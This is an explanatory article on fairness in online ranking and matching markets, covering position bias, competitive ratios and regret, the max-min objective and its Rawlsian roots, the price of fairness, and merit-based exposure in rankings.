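# Fairness in online ranking and matching markets: learning, limited supply and the max-min objective

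## How online markets rank and match, and what there is to share

Fairness in online ranking and matching is a branch of computer science and operations research. Researchers in the field study how a platform can fairly decide who appears on a screen or who gets a job, a ride or a delivery when it must decide on each request immediately. Job boards, ride-hailing apps, hotel sites and online shops are the usual examples. Food banks and health services that place people as they come forward face much the same problem without the profit motive.

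Most algorithms in these markets have served one party. Morik, Singh and colleagues point out in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank* (2020) that designers of ranking systems have aimed to please the user reading the list. In *Rawlsian Fairness in Online Bipartite Matching* (2022), Esmaeili, Duppala and colleagues make a similar criticism of matching, where designers have usually maximised the operator's profit. Any benefit to the sellers on the list or the drivers waiting for a fare was a by-product of these aims.

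### The decision loop

A user opens the app or sends a request. The platform knows something about the user, such as a search query or location, but not what the user would like best. It responds immediately with either a ranked list to choose from or an assignment, such as a particular driver. The user then clicks, books, refuses or leaves. The platform records what happened and adjusts its ranking or matching rule before the next user arrives.

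The standard matching model treats each decision as immediate and irrevocable, because an assignment uses up a driver or an item of stock, and changing a list has no effect once the user has left. Real markets are often a little more flexible. Ride requests stay open for a few minutes, drivers log on and off through the day, and a driver who finishes a trip can take another. *Online Matching* (Huang, Tang and Wajc, 2024) surveys models that allow for each of these, but most of the theory still starts from the simpler model.

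The platform also gets feedback only on the matches it makes. If it sends a rider to one driver, it doesn't learn how the trip would have gone with another. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) is a textbook on learning under this restriction. A "multi-armed bandit" is a gambler's row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where each pull reveals something about that machine only. The gambler has to divide the pulls between exploration, trying machines to learn about them, and exploitation, playing the one that has paid best so far.

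### A small job board

Suppose a job board lists a bakery with one opening, a warehouse with two and a clinic with one. Applicants visit one after another during the day, and each sees the three employers in some order.

The employers are present from the start, so they form the *offline side* of the market. The applicants form the *online side* because they arrive one by one and need an immediate answer. (Both sides may be using the internet.) In ride-hailing models, the drivers are usually offline in this sense and the riders online. An employer's *capacity* is its number of openings, which is how many matches it can take before it leaves the market.

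Suppose that nine in ten applicants look at the employer at the top of the list, five in ten at the one in the middle and two in ten at the one at the bottom. These probabilities are the employers' *exposure*. Applicants tend to look at higher positions more than lower ones regardless of which employer is listed there, which is called *position bias*. Suppose also that 42% of applicants would want the bakery job if they looked at it, 40% the warehouse job and 38% the clinic job. Researchers use averages like these as an item's *merit*, which a platform might use to set the item's fair share of exposure.

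Visitors apply for a job only if they see the listing and are interested in it, so the two probabilities multiply. If the board sorts by merit, then out of every hundred visitors about 38 apply to the bakery, 20 to the warehouse and fewer than 8 to the clinic. A gap of four percentage points in merit becomes a gap of five to one in applications. These numbers are invented, but the multiplication is the standard assumption in this literature. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) applies it to purchases in an online shop. Because clicks depend on both probabilities, it is hard to learn merit from them. When a visitor ignores the clinic, the click data don't show whether the visitor disliked the job or never saw it.

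Judging the board also requires choosing whose outcomes to add up. The comparison can be between *groups*, such as small firms and chains or applicants from two districts, or between *individuals*. On the offline side, comparing individuals means treating each employer as its own group. On the online side, an individual is a single arrival, who visits once and gets one chance.

The cleanest evidence of position bias comes from platforms that shuffled their lists, because a sorted list puts the better items at the top, which makes it hard to separate the effect of position from that of quality. *Online Inference for Dynamic Categorical Regression* (2026) analyses Expedia searches in which the hotels appeared in random order. Among searches that ended in a booking, the estimated advantage of first place over tenth, adjusted for location, price and star rating, was positive on all 122 days.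 *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) reports a large effect in a marketplace for hiring professionals, steep over the first few places and much flatter further down. This effect was considerably smaller than the company's earlier estimate from unshuffled data.

The size of the bias depends on the page. Airbnb had found that shuffling the results of an ordinary search could reduce bookings by 8%. But bookings did not change when it shuffled the results behind a map, where homes appear as pins, according to *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb* (2024). Eye-tracking studies reviewed in *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (2026) also found that people concentrate on the top left of ordinary result pages but favour the middle of the uneven grids used in image search.

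Most of the literature treats users' bias toward top results as a distortion, but *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (2026) models a perfectly rational user who starts at the top because a high rank is good evidence of relevance. If that is even partly right, the exposure each slot receives can change with how much users trust the ranking. A platform that reordered its lists for fairness might lead users to trust the top places less, which would shift the exposure it meant to distribute.

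### Attention, matches and income

The job board shares out attention, matches and income. Its ranking directly controls attention, but more attention doesn't always lead to more matches or income. The bakery draws 38 applications per hundred visitors and has one opening, so nearly all of that attention produces no hire, while the clinic may wait a long time for anyone suitable.

Timee is a large Japanese platform for single shifts of work. Workers mark job templates as favourites and get a notification when a firm posts a shift from one of them. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) found in *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* that recommending the templates workers were most likely to favourite drew attention to popular templates with few shifts to offer. In a simulation built on Timee's data, 57.6% of active job seekers found work per round under that rule, compared with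 70.0% under a rule that showed templates with unfilled openings more often.

The researchers then ran a field experiment, which is rare in this area. For a month in early 2026, the new rule was the default in Aomori prefecture, with nearby Iwate as the comparison. Matches rose although the number of favourites hardly changed. Because the experiment compared only two prefectures, a local event could explain part of the difference. The share of posted openings that workers filled did not detectably change, and Sekiya and colleagues think a month was too short to affect it. Still, the result fits the simulation and is hard to reconcile with the idea that more clicks or favourites must mean more people in work.

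The number of matches also doesn't measure income. A driver with six short trips may take home less than a driver with two long ones, and an applicant matched to a four-hour shift will hardly earn a living from it. Esmaeili and colleagues therefore let each party put its own value on the same match. Drivers may want long trips from riders close by, while a rider may care only that the car is near. People with the same number of matches can then get very different amounts of value from them.

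The operator of a market also has a stake in how listings are ranked. On LinkedIn's job board, employers can pay to promote a listing, so the order of the list affects both the company's revenue and the relevance of what job seekers see. Pourbabaee, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trading off Relevance and Revenue in the Jobs Marketplace*, describe two ways to improve relevance with little loss of revenue: taking seekers' preferences into account, and running auctions that account for the position of each slot. The interests of the operator and job seekers therefore do not always conflict, but a fairness rule still needs to consider the operator's interest because the operator has to adopt it.

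### Two yardsticks

Platforms make decisions without knowing who will arrive or how good the participants are. Theorists use a different measure for the loss caused by each kind of uncertainty.

An algorithm's *competitive ratio* is its expected result divided by the result of a planner who knew every arrival in advance, in the worst case over all possible markets. If the algorithm makes one match where the planner would have made two, its ratio in that market is 1/2.

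This can happen on the job board. Without the warehouse, there are two openings, one at the bakery and one at the clinic. Ana arrives first and could do either job. Ben arrives second and qualifies for only one. If the board sends Ana to the bakery and Ben turns out to be a baker, Ben gets no job and the board has made one match out of a possible two. The same happens if the board sends Ana to the clinic and Ben turns out to be a nurse.

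How bad this looks depends on what one assumes about arrivals, and the literature has three main models.

- In the *adversarial* model, an imaginary opponent who knows the rule chooses the applicants and their order. Whatever fixed choice the board makes for Ana, the opponent sends the wrong Ben, and the ratio is 1/2. Tossing a coin over Ana helps, because the board then makes one and a half matches on average, or 3/4 of the planner's two.
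- In the *random order* model the opponent still picks the applicants, but chance shuffles them. Half the time Ben comes first and takes the only job he can do, which leaves the other for Ana. Even a board with a fixed rule now averages 3/4.
- In the *known distribution* model the board has records of past arrivals and knows how likely each type of applicant is. If nine in ten people in Ben's place are bakers, the board sends Ana to the clinic and averages 1.9 matches out of two.

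The probabilities in a known distribution may stay the same all day or change from hour to hour in a way the platform can foresee. *Group-level Fairness Maximization in Online Bipartite Matching* (Ma, Xu and Xu, 2020) uses a model similar to the constant version. In that model, each type of customer arrives at random moments at a steady, known rate.

The ordering carries over from this toy market to markets of any size. Under adversarial arrivals, the greedy rule, which matches each arrival to any eligible partner still free, guarantees 1/2. The best possible guarantee is 1 − 1/e, about 0.632. An algorithm called Ranking achieves it by drawing one random priority order for the offline side at the start and using it throughout. Huang and colleagues note that making an independent random choice for each arrival cannot beat the greedy rule's 1/2. For random order, Burathep, Erlebach and Moses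 (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Online Bipartite Matching in the Random Arrival Order Model*, give 0.696 as the best guarantee then known, and 0.7299 for a known distribution that stays constant. No algorithm can guarantee more than 0.823 under random order, according to *Online bipartite matching with imperfect advice* (2024).

These ratios are worst-case guarantees, so a real platform may do far better. If a platform assumes a known distribution, its guarantee is only as reliable as the records it uses to estimate that distribution.

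The second measure, *regret*, is the total shortfall over all rounds compared with the best choice possible with full knowledge of the options. If one job satisfies three applicants in four and another satisfies two in four, a board that shows the worse job to a hundred applicants has a regret of 100 × (3/4 − 1/2) = 25 satisfied applicants. Some regret is unavoidable, because the board has to show the worse job to some applicants to find out that it is worse. Theorists want a learning rule's regret to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

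A platform can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The board in Ana's case lost half the matches even though it had complete information about who could do which job. With unlimited openings, the order of arrivals would do no harm, but a board could still spend months promoting the wrong employer.

Neither number, in its usual form, depends on who goes unserved. A ratio of 1/2 is the same whether that person is Ana or Ben. Fairness researchers keep these measures but change what they count. Ma and colleagues, for instance, replace the number of matches with the share of customers served in the worst-served group.

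### What happens when the platform always picks the best-looking option

The obvious rule, showing or matching whatever looks best so far, can get stuck on a worse option. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives an example with two options. One always yields a reward of 1/2. The other yields 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. If the rule tries each once and then always takes the one with the higher average so far, there is a 1/4 chance that the better option yields 0 on its only trial and is never chosen again. Over the next thousand rounds, the expected total reward is then 250 lower than if the better option had been chosen every time.

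Greedy rules are not always this bad. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) describes settings in which they come close to the best possible regret, including some with a great many options. But low regret protects the operator more than the participants. A platform with thousands of similar sellers can stop showing a good one after a single failure with little effect on its total reward, while that seller loses access to the whole market.

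In rankings, position bias makes the concentration worse. Morik and colleagues describe a news site that sorts twenty articles by how many readers each has had so far. The first visitor sees them in random order and happens to read the third. That article then moves to the top, where more people see and read it. The counts never accurately reflect what readers want, even with unlimited data, because they partly depend on where the site put each article.

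This problem would remain even with perfect knowledge of each article's popularity. Suppose 51% of readers want only the ten right-leaning articles and 49% want only the ten left-leaning ones. Sorting by true popularity would show every reader all ten right-leaning articles above all ten left-leaning ones because of a difference of two percentage points.

A platform that wants to share things out differently faces three difficulties. First, it doesn't know participants' merit at the start, and can learn it only by giving exposure to some who may turn out not to deserve it. Second, its supply is limited, so a match that looks fair now can leave nothing for a later arrival who had no other option. Third, somebody has to choose whether to count the outcomes of employers, applicants or the operator, and whether to judge them by the total, by shares in proportion to merit or by the position of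 whoever fares worst. More data would help with the first two difficulties but not the third, which is a choice of values.

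## What it means to maximise the position of the worst-off

One common approach is to judge a market by whoever fares worst in it. Researchers usually call this objective "Rawlsian", after the American philosopher John Rawls, who wrote about justice in whole societies. Computer scientists took one rule from his theory, that the smallest utility should be as large as possible. The rule has several versions, and even who counts as the worst-off participant can depend on the version used.

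### The difference principle

In *Justice as Fairness*, Rawls (1958) proposed two principles for judging practices, by which he meant activities whose rules set out positions with rights and duties, such as markets, parliaments and systems of property. The first gives everyone the most extensive liberty compatible with the same liberty for others. The second permits an inequality only if people can reasonably expect it to "work out for everyone's advantage" and if the positions that carry the benefits are open to all. By "everyone", Rawls meant that a person in any position must have reason to prefer their prospects with the inequality to those without it. This requirement rules out the utilitarian argument, based on total or average well-being, that larger gains to one group can justify losses to another.

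Many arrangements can pass this test at the same time. Suppose a society has equal numbers of workers and entrepreneurs. Letting entrepreneurs keep more of their earnings leads them to invest, which raises wages up to a point. The incomes below are invented.

| Arrangement | Each worker | Each entrepreneur |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 10 | 10 |
| Small incentives | 12 | 15 |
| Large incentives | 14 | 30 |
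| Very large incentives | 13 | 50 |

All three unequal arrangements leave everybody better off than equal division, so the 1958 test cannot distinguish between them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls used the *difference principle*, which selects the arrangement that is best for the least advantaged. Here that is large incentives, because workers get the most, 14, under that arrangement. A utilitarian who measured well-being by income would pick very large incentives. The difference principle allows a wide gap between the two groups as long as narrowing it would leave the workers with less.

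Rawls defended the principle with a thought experiment, which Harsanyi (1975) summarises in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, a critical review of Rawls's book. Self-interested people must agree on their society's institutions from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents or social position. Rawls thought they would choose cautiously and judge each society as if they would end up at the bottom of it. Decision theorists call this way of choosing the maximin rule.

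The matching literature leaves out much of Rawls's theory. Esmaeili and colleagues cite his 1958 essay for "Rawlsian fairness" and equate the term with max-min fairness, but the principle in that essay is everyone's advantage, and Rawls gave the worst-off priority only later. His theory also has people compare their prospects under different institutions, while in a matching model the utility of drivers and riders is the total value of their matches.

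### Two jobs and two workers

Suppose a platform has two jobs to fill and two workers, A and B. A values job 1 at 10 and job 2 at 5. B values job 1 at 4 and job 2 at 1. Both prefer job 1.

| | A does job 1, B does job 2 | A does job 2, B does job 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Values to A and B | 10 and 1 | 5 and 4 |
| Total | 11 | 9 |
| Smallest value | 1 | 4 |
| Product | 10 | 20 |

A platform that maximises the total gives job 1 to A. One that follows the *max-min objective* gives it to B, because a minimum of 4 beats a minimum of 1. Raising the minimum costs 2 units out of 11, or 18% of the total. (The platform also has to know these values, and learning them is a problem of its own.)

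A larger market has too many assignments to list, but there is a quicker way to find the best minimum. *Near-Optimal Privacy-Preserving Learning for Max-Min Fair Multi-Agent Bandits* (Leshem, 2023) builds its algorithm around it. The method is to pick a floor, remove every pairing worth less than that floor, and check whether the remaining pairings still give each worker a separate job. A floor of 4 removes only the pairing of B with job 2, and the assignment on the right of the table survives. A floor of 5 leaves B with no job, so the best possible minimum is 4. In a market with thousands of pairings, the search repeatedly halves the range of floors that might work.

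Leshem also notes that a market usually has several max-min assignments, whereas the assignment with the largest total is almost always unique. The max-min objective depends only on the lowest utility, so outcomes of 4, 5 and 6 for three workers tie with outcomes of 4, 9 and 9, although the latter are plainly better. *Leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the smallest utilities first, then the second smallest, and so on, so it selects 4, 9 and 9. Rawls allowed for the same refinement, which he called the lexical difference principle. Esmaeili and colleagues distinguish max-min from leximin, but *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) uses "max-min fairness" for the leximin version.

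The total and the minimum sit at opposite ends of a family of objectives called *alpha-fairness*. The platform chooses a number α of zero or more, and then looks for the utilities u₁, …, u_N that maximise

Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1−α).

At α = 0 this is the ordinary sum of the utilities. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the sum of the logarithms of the utilities is used instead. Maximising that sum is the same as maximising the product of the utilities, and the result is called *proportional fairness*. As α grows without limit, the objective approaches max-min.

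A small gain to someone with utility u has weight 1/u^α. When α is 1, a gain to a person at utility 1 counts ten times as much as the same gain to a person at utility 10, and when α is 2 it counts a hundred times as much. For A and B, a platform would give job 1 to B once α exceeds about 0.44, which is still far from Rawls's max-min rule.

Mathematics alone cannot determine the right α. In *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012) begin their study of how to design an objective by conceding that the notion of the right objective "can be fairly nebulous".

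### Who is worst off, and by what measure

A platform that wants to raise the minimum must first decide whether to compare individuals or groups. Suppose two drivers from the north of a city earn 0 and 10 in a day, and two from the south earn 4 each. If the platform compares group averages, the south is worse off, at 4 against 5. If it compares individuals, the worst-off driver is the northerner who earned nothing. The choice therefore determines whether the next fare goes to the south or the north.

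In Esmaeili and colleagues' model, group fairness is measured by the lowest expected utility per member across groups. Individual fairness is measured by the lowest expected utility of any one offline participant or, on the online side, of whoever arrives in any single round. Esmaeili and colleagues also proved that an algorithm cannot fully guarantee both group and individual fairness. A group average is easier to estimate than one driver's expected utility, and it is the natural measure if the worry is discrimination between districts. However, as in the example, it can hide a badly served driver in a prosperous group.

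The unit of measurement matters just as much. On raw values, B is the worse-off worker in both assignments of the two jobs. But A could get at most 10, and B at most 4. If the platform measures each worker's result as a share of their personal best, giving job 1 to B leaves B at 100% and A at 50%, so A is the worse-off worker. If the platform can assign the jobs by lottery, it gains nothing on raw values, since any chance of job 1 for A lowers B's expected value below 4. On shares, the best lottery gives job 1 to A with probability 0.4. A then expects 7 and B expects 2.8, which is 70% of the best for each.

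Which version is fairer depends on what the numbers mean. If they are wages in the same currency, 4 is less than 5 and B has the stronger claim. If each worker rated the jobs on a private scale, A's 5 and B's 4 are not comparable, and using shares at least avoids comparing them directly. Proportional fairness avoids this problem because multiplying all of B's ratings by ten multiplies every product by ten and leaves the choice unchanged.

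Systems that ration supplies usually measure a claimant's position by a rate. *Fair Dynamic Rationing* (Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz, 2021) studies how a central agency should divide medical equipment among states whose needs emerge at different times, as happened in the United States early in the COVID-19 pandemic. It maximises the lowest *fill rate*, the share of a claimant's demand that the agency meets, and describes this as in the spirit of Rawlsian justice. The paper uses a rate because demands differ in size. Suppose one hospital needs 100 ventilators, another needs 10 and the agency has 55. Equal fill rates would give them 50 and 5. Maximising the smaller of the two allocations would give the small hospital all 10 and leave the large one with 45. A patient at the large hospital would then have less than half the chance of a ventilator that a patient at the small one has, which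 is hard to defend.

Rates also have a drawback, because claimants report their own demand and can gain by asking for more. If the small hospital doubled its request to 20, the equal fill rate would fall from 50% to about 46%, but the hospital would receive about 9 ventilators instead of 5.

The minimum can also be the same for every assignment. If there is a third worker, C, who can do neither job, every assignment has a minimum of zero, including the one that leaves A and B idle, so max-min ranks them all equally. Proportional fairness has the same problem, since every product is zero. Measuring by shares doesn't help either, because C's share is zero divided by zero. The platform can drop C from the comparison if it knows for certain that nobody could serve C. Leximin works without deciding whether to drop C. Since the lowest value is zero in every assignment, it compares the next lowest,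 where 4 is higher than 1, and picks the same assignment as before.

Leximin does not help when serving C even slightly would make A and B much worse off. If the platform could raise C's utility from 0 to 0.1 by cutting A's and B's to 0.2 each, leximin would require it to do so, because it compares the lowest utilities first. In a real system, C could be a remote village on a delivery map or an applicant with very unusual requirements.

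### Fair chances and fair outcomes

A platform that uses lotteries must also decide whether to judge fairness before or after the draw. Suppose two equally suitable applicants each value a job at 1, and the platform tosses a coin to decide who gets it. Each has an expected value of 1/2 before the toss, but afterwards one has the job and the other has nothing.

*Ex-ante fairness* is the minimum of the claimants' expected outcomes, which is 1/2 here. *Ex-post fairness* is the expected value of the minimum outcome, which is 0 here because one claimant gets nothing however the coin lands. Ex-post fairness can never exceed ex-ante fairness, because the lowest outcome on any occasion is at most what any given claimant receives then.

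Ex-post fairness does not distinguish the coin toss from a platform that always gives the job to its favourite, since both score 0. Ex-ante fairness does, scoring them 1/2 and 0, but it rates the coin toss as highly as splitting an eight-hour shift into two four-hour shifts, where everyone gets some work. Manshadi and colleagues prove guarantees for both measures. In their problem the supplies are divisible and the uncertainty comes from demand, so an ex-post guarantee protects the claimants against an unlucky sequence of requests, whereas an ex-ante guarantee concerns only each claimant's own average.

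Esmaeili and colleagues define all their fairness objectives ex ante, so a driver covered by such a guarantee may still get no work on a particular day. That matters less for people who stay in the market. If two claimants toss a coin for one job a day over a hundred days, each expects 50 jobs, and the unluckier one gets about 46 on average. If they take turns, both get exactly 50. An applicant on the online side, who visits once and leaves, has no later draw to make up for a bad one, so ex-ante fairness offers them only a fair chance. Whether that is enough depends on the stakes, which are much higher for a ventilator than for one shift of work.

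### The price of fairness

Moving job 1 from A to B reduced the total by 18%. In 2011, Dimitris Bertsimas, Vivek Farias and Nikolaos Trichakis asked how large such a loss could be. They defined the *price of fairness* as the share of the largest possible total that a decision-maker gives up by choosing a fair allocation.

Their best-known bounds rest on two assumptions. The set of achievable utilities has to be convex, which means that the decision-maker can reach any mixture of two achievable outcomes, by dividing the resource or by drawing lots. And all participants must have the same maximum achievable utility, the amount each could get if the decision-maker cared about nobody else. With n participants, the loss is then at most

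- 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min fairness
- 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under proportional fairness.

For ten participants, this comes to about 67% of the total under max-min and 47% under proportional fairness. For two, the figures are 11% and 8.6%, and for a hundred they are 96% and 81%.

A small example shows how losses this large arise. A clinic has 60 hours of staff time and ten patients. Five patients need 12 hours each for a full course of treatment, the other five need 60 hours each, and a partial course brings a proportional part of the benefit. To maximise the total benefit, the clinic fully treats the five patients who need 12 hours, for a total of 5. Under max-min, every patient must get the same share of a course. Treating all ten fully would take 360 hours, so each gets a sixth of a course and the total benefit falls to 1.67. This loss of two-thirds is just short of the bound, and it occurs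 because most of the hours go to patients who gain little from each hour.

Proportional fairness divides the hours equally here, at 6 per patient. Each quick case gets half a course and each slow case gets a tenth, so the total is 3, a loss of 40%. The worst mix for proportional fairness is slightly different, with three patients who need 20 hours and seven who need 60. The best total is then 3 and the proportionally fair total is 1.6, a loss of nearly 47%.

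These are upper bounds, and later work has lowered some of them. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* shows that for two participants with equal maxima, proportional fairness reduces the total by at most 6.7%, where the 2011 bound allowed 8.6%. The loss reaches 6.7% when each person could have at most 1 unit and each unit given to the first reduces what the second can have by 0.73. The highest total comes from giving the first person 1 and the second 0.27, while the proportionally fair split gives them 0.68 and 0.5.

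The assumption of equal maxima is harder to satisfy in a market. If utilities only express how each person ranks the options, we can rescale them to make the maxima equal. We can't do this when the units mean something in themselves, such as money, minutes of delay or years of life. The 2011 paper deals with unequal maxima by measuring max-min fairness in shares of the most each participant could get, the version that made A the worst-off. The loss in total utility can then be much larger. If one person could get 1,000 from a machine and nine others could get 1 each, and all ten get a tenth of its time, the total is about 101 instead of 1,000. *Tight Bounds* proves that the loss is greatest in cases like this, where one participant's maximum is much larger than all the others.

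A real system may lose far less. The same paper reviews earlier studies, including one by Dickerson and colleagues (2014), which found that the price of fairness is small in the standard model of kidney exchange. In Hasankhani and Khademi's (2022) model of the American heart transplant system, proportional fairness had a lower price than max-min fairness, consistent with the theory. A platform can estimate its own price of fairness by running the total-maximising rule and the fair rule on the same records. The general bounds are most useful as a warning about markets with many participants who differ widely in how much it costs to serve them.

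### How much of this is Rawls?

The utilitarian economist Harsanyi raised the same worry about how much maximin sacrifices, long before anyone calculated the loss. He first considered the rule as a guide to personal choice. Suppose you live in New York and have two job offers, a tedious one nearby and an excellent one in Chicago that you can accept only by flying there. The worst outcome of choosing the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires you to take the tedious job, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that anyone who lived by this rule could never cross a street, because a car might hit them.

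Harsanyi also challenges the difference principle itself. In his example, two patients have pneumonia and there is enough antibiotic for only one. One patient is otherwise healthy and would recover with the drug, while the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Under the difference principle, the drug goes to the cancer patient, who is worse off, but Harsanyi thinks that by both utilitarian and common-sense standards it should go to the other. In his own version of the veil of ignorance, everyone has an equal chance of being each member of society, so a rational chooser would favour the society with the highest average utility. He argues that following maximin amounts to being nearly certain that you will be the unluckiest person in society, and that nothing justifies that belief.

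In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, Rawls (1974) replied to an earlier draft of this criticism. He said that maximin as a standard of fair distribution and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices were "two very different things", and gave reasons for the standard that do not depend on the rule. If those reasons hold, the Chicago example is no longer an objection to his position, but the antibiotic example still is. Rawls answered that maximin was "a macro not a micro principle", never meant for small-scale decisions such as how a doctor treats patients.

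Harsanyi found this reply inept. He argued that a doctor's choice between two patients becomes a national policy as soon as a country has to decide which kinds of patient its health service will favour, and he asked how many people must be involved before the moral principles change. His point is strong. *Tight Bounds* reports that in 2021, 43,617 new patients joined the American waiting list for kidneys and surgeons performed 25,490 transplants. The rule that ranks those patients affects tens of thousands of lives a year, and it raises the same question as the antibiotic example. Rawls has a better reason for the distinction than the number of people involved. His principles govern the background institutions that shape people's prospects over a whole life, and he had warned in 1958 against demanding that each transaction be just in isolation. A person who does badly in one allocation may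 be well off overall.

Neither side of this exchange gives much support to someone designing a matching algorithm. Rawls holds that his principle does not apply to dividing one stock among named claimants, while Harsanyi holds that it applies and gives bad answers. The best case for calling such an algorithm Rawlsian rests on the 1958 essay, which covers practices in general, lists markets among them and allows the "persons" concerned to be firms or other associations. A platform's ranking rule, applied in the same way to millions of people, fits that description fairly well. But the essay requires that everyone benefit. The priority of the worst-off comes from the 1971 book, whose subject is the basic structure of society, so the label "Rawlsian", as usually applied, combines the essay's scope with the book's principle.

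Two other parts of the theory are missing from the algorithms. Rawls measured people's positions in *primary goods*, such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth, which anyone would want whatever their plans in life. The number of rides a driver gets in an afternoon contributes at most a little to one of these. He also ranked his principles. *Towards Just AI Systems*, an essay on Rawlsian ideas in algorithmic fairness, stresses that liberty comes first, so a gain for the poorest cannot justify a loss of freedom or political equality. Fair access to positions also comes before the difference principle. A ride-hailing company could raise the income of its poorest drivers by refusing all new applicants. The minimum over its current drivers would go up, but the calculation would leave out the people it turned away. Rawls would have objected to denying them fair access, however much the current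 drivers gained.

The veil of ignorance argument is also somewhat weaker when the stakes are small. People choosing a society's institutions have reason to be cautious, because they will have to live under them and a bad result could ruin their lives. Someone choosing a dispatch rule without knowing which driver they would be might risk only a slow week, and could perhaps switch to another app. That person might sensibly accept a slightly lower minimum in exchange for a much higher average. The argument is stronger when a platform is the only source of work in a town.

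Later in his life Rawls relied less on caution. In *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, Otsuka (2025) examines a defence based on reciprocity that Rawls gave in a later book. It starts from an equal division of income and wealth, and those who gain more than that must do so on terms that also benefit those who gain less. This fits the workers and entrepreneurs above, whose cooperation made the total grow, but it fits A and B poorly, because giving the better job to A does nothing for B, and giving it to B takes value from A. When the stock is fixed, max-min becomes a rule for dividing it, and the incentives that Rawls used to justify inequality have no role.

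Barsotti and Koçer (2022), in *MinMax fairness*, still defend Rawls's theory as the basis for a solution to algorithmic bias. Their approach applies the max-min idea to losses, aiming to make the largest loss as small as possible. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, argues that the disagreement was never a technical one about decision theory. On this reading, Rawls's set-up expresses autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi's expresses an impersonal concern in which everyone's utility goes into one average. If so, a platform cannot settle the matter by finding a mistake in either derivation. It has to decide whether its drivers are entitled to a justification that each of them could accept, or whether a good average is justification enough.

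In the postscript to his review, Harsanyi concedes that max-min can serve as an approximation in practical work such as tax design, because it relies less than utilitarianism on detailed comparisons between people's utilities. A platform that cannot compare how much an extra hour of work is worth to different drivers may still be able to tell which driver has had the fewest hours.

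## Sharing exposure across a sequence of rankings

Suppose a platform already knows that 51% of users would want the first of two items if they saw it, and 49% would want the second. In a common model of position bias, the chance that a user looks at an item is 1/log₂(1 + rank), which gives the first place an exposure of 1 and the second an exposure of 0.63. If the platform always sorts by relevance, the second item gets 37% less exposure than the first, although it is only 4% less relevant.

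No single ranking can avoid this, because one of the items has to come second, but the platform can change the order from user to user. The two exposures always add up to 1.63, so shares in proportion to merit would be 0.83 and 0.80. The first item gets 0.83 on average if it is on top for about 54% of users. Researchers call exposure in proportion to merit *merit-based exposure*.

Users lose very little under the mixture. With fixed sorting, the average user sees 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 0.63 = 0.819 items they want, compared with 0.816 under the mixture, about 0.4% less. This sum of relevance times exposure is the usual measure of ranking quality, and researchers often report it as a share of the best possible value.

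### From a table of probabilities to actual rankings

Twenty articles have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, so a platform can't find the best mixture by checking them all. An item's exposure depends only on how often it appears at each rank, so Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, instead use a table of those probabilities, with a row for each item and a column for each rank. Each row adds up to 1 because every item must have a rank, and each column adds up to 1 because each rank holds one item.

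Write Pᵢⱼ for the probability that item i appears at rank j, vⱼ for the exposure at rank j and uᵢ for the item's relevance. Then

- the exposure of item i is Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ
- the quality of the whole scheme is Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢ Pᵢⱼ vⱼ.

Both are linear in the probabilities, and so is the requirement that every group get the same average exposure per unit of merit. Therefore, finding the best fair table is a linear program, with 400 unknowns for twenty articles. The same method works if the platform instead requires equal exposure regardless of merit, or clicks in proportion to merit.

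On the small job board, the three places had exposures of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and the employers had merits of 0.42, 0.40 and 0.38. This table makes exposure proportional to merit:

| | Top | Middle | Bottom | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 0.384 | 0.304 | 0.312 | 0.56 |
| Warehouse | 0.312 | 0.384 | 0.304 | 0.53 |
| Clinic | 0.304 | 0.312 | 0.384 | 0.51 |

The board still has to show each visitor a single ranking. Birkhoff and von Neumann proved that any table of this kind comes from some mixture of rankings. To find one, the board picks a ranking whose placements all have positive probability, such as bakery, warehouse, clinic. It gives that ranking the smallest of those probabilities, here 0.384, subtracts that amount from the three cells and repeats with what remains. The next ranking is warehouse, clinic, bakery, with probability 0.312, and the last is clinic, bakery, warehouse,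 with 0.304. Each step empties at least one cell, so the process ends after at most n² rankings for n items.

Out of a hundred visitors, about 24 now apply to the bakery, 21 to the warehouse and 19 to the clinic. Under fixed sorting, fewer than 8 applied to the clinic. Total applications fall from 65.4 to 64.1.

The program can also enforce fairness between groups. Singh and Joachims give the example of six applicants for a software job, three men with relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78 and three women with 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by relevance gives the men an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. The women therefore get 45% less exposure than the men, although the paper reports a shortfall of 30%, which is roughly the difference between the two averages. Solving the program for these figures gives lists that alternate between men and women, with a man on top about 57% of the time,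 and reduces ranking quality by 0.4%. Group exposure is then proportional to group merit, but the first man still gets more than twice the exposure of the last woman. Treating each applicant as a group of one removes that gap but increases the loss in quality to 0.7%.

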